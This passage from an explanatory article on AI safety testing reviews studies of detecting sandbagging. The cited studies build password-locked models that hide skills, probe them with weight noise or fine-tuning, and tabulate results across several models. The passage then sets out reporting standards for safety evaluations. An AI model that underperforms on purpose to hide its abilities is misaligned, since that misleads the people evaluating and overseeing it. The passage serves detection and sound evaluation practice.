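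The method has worked less well on models trained to underperform. Researchers build such models by password-locking, training them to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Tice and colleagues had success with two of these models. But in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise to the activations of a password-locked maths model and found no improvement at temperature 0. At temperature 1, even the best of 100 noise draws helped only slightly.

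In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute tested weight noise on two password-locked models. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. The ratios varied too much between tasks to tell the two cases apart. Training on a single correct answer recovered the hidden performance much more reliably, although it sometimes improved honest models too.

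*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared weight noise with fine-tuning on correct answers. The table shows how accurately each model answered general-knowledge questions when prompted to underperform.

| Model | Unmodified | With weight noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% |
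| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% |

On two password-locked models, accuracy with noise was only about 16%, compared with 58% and 51% when the models were shown five worked examples. On a harder-to-unlock variant, accuracy with noise was almost zero. So although a large rise in score under noise is good evidence of a hidden ability, a score that doesn't rise isn't evidence that the model is performing as well as it can.

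### What a test report should state

A report on a safety test should give the temperature and any rule that shortens the list of candidate tokens, and these settings should match the deployed system's. It should list the seeds and state whether repeated runs gave identical text. It should also give the judge model's name, its temperature, and how often it changes its verdict on the same answer.

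Testers should report every failure rate with the number of samples per prompt and a range of uncertainty. Two harmful answers in 20 samples give a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Testers should report zero harmful answers in 20 as "below 14%", because "0%" implies far more certainty than 20 samples can support. The uncertainty of an average over prompts depends mainly on the number of different prompts, because extra samples of one prompt give no information about the others. Comparisons between training methods also need repeated training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large changes in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

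The report should list the worst prompts separately from the average, with their failure rates measured on fresh samples, because luck will exaggerate the rates in the samples used to pick them. If 876 prompts all had a true failure rate of 5% and the tester drew 20 samples from each, the worst would probably show a rate of 25% or more. Another 300 samples of that prompt would show a rate of about 5%, while a prompt with a true rate of 25% would still fail about a quarter of the time.
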